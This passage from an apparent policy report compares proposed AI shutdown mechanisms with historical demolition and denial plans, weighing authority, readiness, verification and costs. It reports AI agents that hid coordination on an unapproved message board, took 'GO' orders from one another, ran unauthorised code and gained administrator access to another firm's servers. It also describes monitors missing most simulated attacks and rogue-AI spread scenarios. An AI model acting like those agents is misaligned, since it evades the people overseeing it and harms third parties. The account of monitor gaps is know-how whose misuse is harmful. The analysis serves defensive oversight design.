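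Relying on trained staff instead of an emergency power-off button is probably better for a fire, since staff on site can cut the power within minutes and nobody can press a button by accident. It is worse for a rogue AI, because it brings back the dependence on an operator who may be unwilling or deceived. Where there is a button, it normally covers one room, and a large campus has many. A government that wanted to use the buttons against a rogue AI would need people at each site with the authority to press them. Firefighters can have the power cut because the building is on fire, but it is doubtful that the same authority would cover a program running on a machine that is otherwise working normally.

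### Cutting the network

Disconnecting the network is often the better first move. An agent with no outside connection can't attack anyone or send a copy of itself elsewhere. The machines also stay on, so investigators can examine them. In the Brown example, the building's operator could unplug the firm's cables in minutes without affecting other tenants.

Cutting off a datacentre is much harder if its operator refuses. Large datacentres use several internet carriers and more than one source of power, so that one failure does not cut them off. Officials would have to reach every carrier, and probably the exchanges where networks meet. A long-standing American law lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No president has used it against a datacentre, and a rogue cyber agent on leased machines is not obviously a threat of war.

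In January 2011, Egypt's government disconnected almost the whole country from the internet by ordering its few large providers to shut down. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for several more days. Protesters gained little from that exception, but an AI agent might need only one working connection. The United States has thousands of providers, so officials would find it far harder to be sure they had reached them all.

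Each additional company that can receive such an order gives an attacker another chance to forge one. Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who plausibly asks "can be commandeered as easily as halted". A carrier's night shift would need a way to check, within minutes, that an order to disconnect a hospital's datacentre came from the government. Ringing back to confirm would help only if the call avoided any system the attacker controlled.

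### A system spread over many sites

Everything so far applies to an AI running in one place or a few. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what a government could do about an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. The study examines three extreme measures that one country could in principle take quickly and by itself: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. Vermeer finds that all three have a mixed chance of success and that each would risk serious collateral damage.

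The electromagnetic pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground and could damage power grids and electronics over a very wide area. Its effects are hard to predict. An American test over the Pacific in July 1962 put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' lights stayed on. A shielded datacentre might survive a pulse that ruined equipment in the hospitals around it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosion for the start of an attack, so this option could cause a catastrophe even if the AI was less dangerous than people feared.

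Nobody can turn off the whole internet, because it consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks. A government might be able to shut down part of it, which could slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from working together, but each copy could still run wherever it already was. The people responding to the emergency would lose many of their own communications, along with payments, deliveries and much of the medical system. A shutdown of a few hours would do less harm, but the AI could wait for it to end.

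Specialised AI programs would do the least physical damage if they worked. They might track down copies of the rogue system, or multiply and use up the computing power it needed. They would have to be at least as good as the rogue system at getting into other people's computers, and they could damage unaffected machines or escape control themselves. A government would need to build and test them long before an emergency, and decide by then whether to let them enter private computers without the owners' permission.

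## How the AI shutdown designs compare with the historical plans

The table lists the answers to the report's four questions for each historical case. Where the asset survived, the last column gives the likely effect of losing it.

| Case | Who could give the order | How ready it was | Did it work? | Did the loss stop the adversary, or would it have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mülheim bridge, 1944 | Nobody gave one | Charges in place with the front 60 km away | It went off by accident | No adversary was near |
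| Remagen bridge, 1945 | An officer who had arrived that morning | Charges laid the day before, with a weak backup | No | No, the Allies had boats and floating bridges |
| Hitler's demolition decree, 1945 | Hitler | Little time or transport | Mostly not, because people refused or stalled | No |
| Toulon fleet, 1942 | Captains under standing orders, and their admiral | Crews aboard with explosives and flooding valves | Yes | Largely, but the Allies lost the ships too |
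| Palembang refineries, 1942 | Unclear | Prepared, but the attack came about a day early | Mostly at one refinery, hardly at the other | For a time |
| Chonhar road bridges, 2022 | A local commander, though a marine tried without an order | Circuits checked twice a month | No | It might have delayed the first troops and hampered later supplies |
| Swiss and West German barriers, Cold War | Unpublished in Switzerland, probably local commanders in West Germany | Swiss explosives built in, West German explosives in stores | Never needed | Unknown |
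| Middle Eastern oil, from 1949 | Mainly the US Secretary of State and the British government | Incomplete at every site under American responsibility | Never ordered | Unknown |
| Atomic demolition munitions, Cold War | The US president | Weapons in Europe, but approval about a day away | Never used | Unknown |
| Nuclear weapon locks, from 1962 | Weapons stay locked without an order | Always on once fitted, but slow to install | No known attempt to break one | Probably, at least for a while |

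### Which problems recur

Unready equipment is the recurring problem with the strongest evidence, because it spoiled two real attempts, at Remagen and Chonhar. The firing circuits at both had passed their last test. The oil planners never had explosives, finished plans and a willing company at the same American site. A safety wire also disabled many American submarine warheads for a time.

Late authorization comes up about as often, but the evidence for it is weaker. Remagen is the only case where the defenders probably lost the asset because they waited for an order. For the oilfields and the atomic demolition munitions, the delays are planners' estimates that were never tested in war. Predelegation didn't fully solve the problem, since one captain at Toulon had standing orders to scuttle his ship and still asked for a written order.

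Operators refused or stalled in the Ruhr, in Saudi Arabia and at Remagen. The mine managers wanted to keep their mines, Aramco wanted to keep its concession, and Scheller wanted to keep the bridge open for retreating German artillery. In each case, the people who had to carry out the demolition faced an immediate loss that mattered less to the planners. The crews at Toulon also faced a loss, because they were sinking their own ships, but they had little else to protect by refusing.

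Other lessons rest on one case each. Mülheim is the only bridge here that a false activation destroyed. Toulon is the only place where a second, independent method clearly rescued the plan, since Remagen's backup charge exploded but failed to bring down the bridge. The killings at Balikpapan are the only reprisals. All of these could easily happen again, but one case of each is not enough to estimate how often.

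Counting the failures would also give a misleading success rate. The Germans blew up most of the Rhine bridges as the Americans reached them, but few people have written about those demolitions, and Remagen is famous because it was an exception. But accidents may be under-recorded, since an army that keeps its sites secret can also keep accidents secret.

Research on AI has a similar bias. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Stops that came early enough to prevent any harm would often have gone unreported. His more useful finding concerns the cases where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did. Those involving fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked a person with clear authority, while those involving robots, vehicles and AI agents mostly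 lacked the technical means.

### Six tests for four designs

The AI designs have almost no track record, so the assessments in the table are based on written descriptions. The table covers Petrie's version of chip licences, the order to a developer in H.R. 9917, the facility shutdown in NC12, and the automatic shutdown that OpenAI describes as its aim.

| Test | Chip licences | Government order to the developer | Facility shutdown | Automatic shutdown by the company |
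|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the order come from someone the adversary does not control? | Yes, if the signing keys are safe | Yes, but the developer's staff and systems must carry it out | Yes, but staff in the building must carry it out | Only if the monitor and switch are separate from the AI |
| Does it work with communications cut? | Yes, once the licence runs out | No | Only if staff may act without an order | Yes, if the monitor can still see the AI and reach the switch |
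| Can people rehearse it? | Yes, on a small batch of chips | Yes, but the bill does not require it | Partly, because a full rehearsal stops every customer | Yes, often and cheaply |
| Does the operator have reason to obey? | It hardly matters, because the chips stop anyway | Fines, set against lost income | Criminal penalties, set against angry customers | The company chose the system, but could also turn it off |
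| Can people reverse it? | Yes, unless someone destroys all the keys | Yes | Yes, but slowly and with some risk to equipment | Yes |
| Can anyone check it was done? | Not easily at a captured site | Yes, by audit, except for hidden copies | Yes, from outside the building | Only with the company's help |

A chip licence, like the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, can stop a captor without anyone sending a message, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls it the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. Under the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the chip's allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. An invader who took a datacentre after a blackout could not use licences that had not yet expired. But after an ordinary power failure that outlasted the batteries and generators, the rightful operator would also need new licences before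 any chip could restart.

Licences are much weaker against a compromised model, because it might have days of approved work left. Petrie also doesn't say who decides whether to renew them, so the design still needs someone with release authority.

The American government has already tried something close to an order to the developer. On 12 June 2026 it called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not take them down in that time. A formal letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. The order covered only foreign nationals, but as Perez explains, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic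 had trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

Nine hours is fairly quick for a government and a company that disagreed about the danger, but it would be slow against an active attack. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of machines by the next day. The June case was also easy, because Anthropic had full control of its models and its telephones worked. A law like H.R. 9917 could shorten the wait before the letter, at least for incidents on its list, but the company would still need time to act on an order it thought was wrong.

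A facility shutdown is the easiest of the four to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking a site's power draw, taking account of its backup supply, or possibly using thermal imaging. Staff can also cut the power by hand, without trusting any software that the AI might have reached. But the shutdown is hard to rehearse, because a full rehearsal would cost almost as much as a false activation. Drills would probably stop short of the last step or shut down one hall. Such a drill could confirm that the minister's message gets through and still miss a faulty breaker in the rest of the building.

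OpenAI does not yet have automatic shutdown, but it has made pausing the default when people are unsure. Under the interim rule in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At Remagen, the default was to leave the bridge standing until an officer ordered its demolition. The default matters because people often fail to stop things even when the rules require it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but Perez cites a study finding that they do so only about 3% of the time.

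A faster switch would not have helped in July until somebody understood what was happening. One OpenAI team saw an agent using an unapproved message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a server failure in early July did not know how significant that was. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. The company says, in hindsight, that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the monitors it had at the time were not running on those tests.

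Monitors also miss many attacks. For its report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. An automatic switch connected to it would have been useless against those 20 attacks, however quickly the switch worked.

Gruetzemacher wants a circuit-breaker that has been tampered with to disconnect the AI by default, just as the self-protecting nuclear weapons disable themselves. This is a sound defence against intruders, but any fault that resembled tampering would also stop the service. That risk is easier to accept if only a small part of the service stops. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells a product that can halt a single request, session or agent by blocking its credentials, and can halt a whole company account in an emergency.

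The four designs suit different situations. For a compromised model on its developer's own machines, automatic pauses and an order to the developer look most useful, with a hand-operated power cut in reserve. For a captured datacentre, only licences would help much, and chips that use them are not yet on sale.

### When a switch is worth keeping armed

Keeping any of these switches ready costs money every year, and in most years there will be no emergency. It is worth doing if:

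**yearly chance of a real emergency × chance the switch works × loss averted > expected yearly cost of false activations + upkeep**

The loss averted by destroying a bridge or shutting down a model is the difference that action makes, which can be much less than the value of the asset. Destroying the bridge at Remagen would have made little difference because the Allies had other ways across the Rhine, and shutting down a model would make little difference if copies were running elsewhere.

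The switch is usually less likely to work than it looks, because five steps must all succeed. Somebody must notice the emergency, the right person must decide to act, the order must arrive, the staff must obey it, and the equipment must work. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

Now suppose a company can stop its model on the word of one duty officer, and is considering a rule that a second officer must agree. The rule would prevent most false activations, but finding the second officer takes time, and sometimes the stop would come too late. **All the numbers here are invented.**

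| | One officer | Two officers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a real emergency | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance the switch works | 60% | 40% |
| Loss averted if it works | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| **Expected yearly benefit** | **$6 million** | **$4 million** |
| False activations | 1 every 2 years | 1 every 10 years |
| Cost of each false activation | $4 million | $4 million |
| Yearly cost of false activations | $2 million | $0.4 million |
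| Yearly upkeep | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected yearly cost** | **$3 million** | **$1.4 million** |
| **Benefit minus cost** | **$3 million** | **$2.6 million** |

The switch is worth having either way, but the safety rule makes it slightly worse. The rule saves $1.6 million a year in false activations and gives up $2 million a year in protection. The company would notice the saving, because false activations would happen every couple of years, but it might not notice the lost protection for decades.

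Which switch is better depends on how likely an emergency is. If the chance of a real emergency were 1 in 400, the one-officer switch would only break even, while the two-officer switch would be worth $0.6 million a year. The same reasoning makes the German order to take charges off the bridges after Mülheim look more sensible. In October 1944 the Allies were far from the Rhine, so an unarmed bridge was a small risk. By March 1945 the same caution was much more dangerous. A plan can require two officers in quiet times and one in a crisis, but somebody has to recognise the crisis, as Bratge did at Remagen when his headquarters did not.

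This rule has serious weaknesses when applied to AI. Nobody knows the yearly chance of an emergency, and informed estimates would differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The company also pays for upkeep and much of the cost of a false activation, while most of the loss from a real emergency could fall on other people. Left to itself, the company would probably keep its switch less ready than the public would want.

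Very large losses cause a different problem, because they let almost any switch pass. If the loss averted in the example were $2 trillion, the expected benefit would be $6 billion a year, enough to justify even a switch that went off every week. Accepting such a switch would be reasonable for pausing a chatbot but reckless for a measure whose false activation could itself be a catastrophe, such as an atomic demolition munition or a shutdown of a country's power grid. In those cases, the benefit and the harm from false activation are both enormous, and neither is known with any accuracy.

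### Where the comparison breaks down

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching a system off solves the problem only if people recognise the danger in time, find the components involved, and stop them without creating a greater hazard. The defenders of a bridge knew where it was, but an AI system may have no single location because anyone with access can copy its weights.

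Model weights can be copied, which makes denial harder than it was at Palembang, where the Japanese needed months to restart a refinery. But copying also helps the owner, because a developer with a secure backup can erase the weights at a threatened datacentre and still have the model, whereas an army that blew up a bridge lost it. Erasing the local copies by mistake would cause some downtime, so staff could be allowed to erase them much earlier than anyone would have dared to wreck a refinery.

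The adversary may also be inside the chain of command. Human plotters have been, apparently including the Turkish commander at Incirlik, but an AI could be in the logs, the messages and the shutdown software all at once. Human attackers have already targeted safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez writes that they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

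In July, OpenAI's agents also took orders from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although no person had approved the action. All this counts against any shutdown method that depends on computers the AI can reach, including automatic shutdown. It favours signing keys kept out of the AI's reach, hand-operated switches, and confirmation over a separate channel.

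The historical plans also mostly assumed more time than an AI shutdown might allow. At Remagen the defenders had most of an afternoon, and the oil planners expected to have days. An AI agent might do its damage within minutes, before anyone could consult a minister. That strengthens the case for predelegation to a duty officer or a machine, although predelegation also raises the risk of false activation. But the need for speed is easy to exaggerate. About seven weeks passed between when OpenAI first saw the message board and when it decided to stop the tests. Even a slow human chain of command could have ended that incident with ample time to spare if the right people had understood the warning.

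The most encouraging difference is that a company can stop a model, time how long it takes, and start it again. Friesenhahn could test his circuit but could not practise blowing up the bridge. A developer could run the whole procedure every month, including at night, with the usual manager on holiday and the main network link disconnected, and then fix whatever failed. This would address the best-supported problem in the historical cases, which is that equipment worked during an inspection but failed when people needed it.

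Familiarity with a stop control may also make people more likely to use it. In February 2026 an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, a person pressed the button within about two minutes, as Perez recounts. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

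Shutting down a model does not undo what it has already done, even if the model can be restarted. In one of Perez's imagined cases, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants need days to recover, even though stopping the agent takes only a moment. Restarting is also tempting when it is easy, and OpenAI resumed its tests in early July although the agents' behaviour had not changed. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a restricted "safe mode" first.

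Few rules cover restarting an AI system after a shutdown. Perez examined forty laws, policies and company frameworks on AI and found only seven with binding requirements to be able to stop a system. None of them fully explained when it could start again. A drill should therefore include the restart, and someone outside the team that wants its model back should decide whether it is safe.
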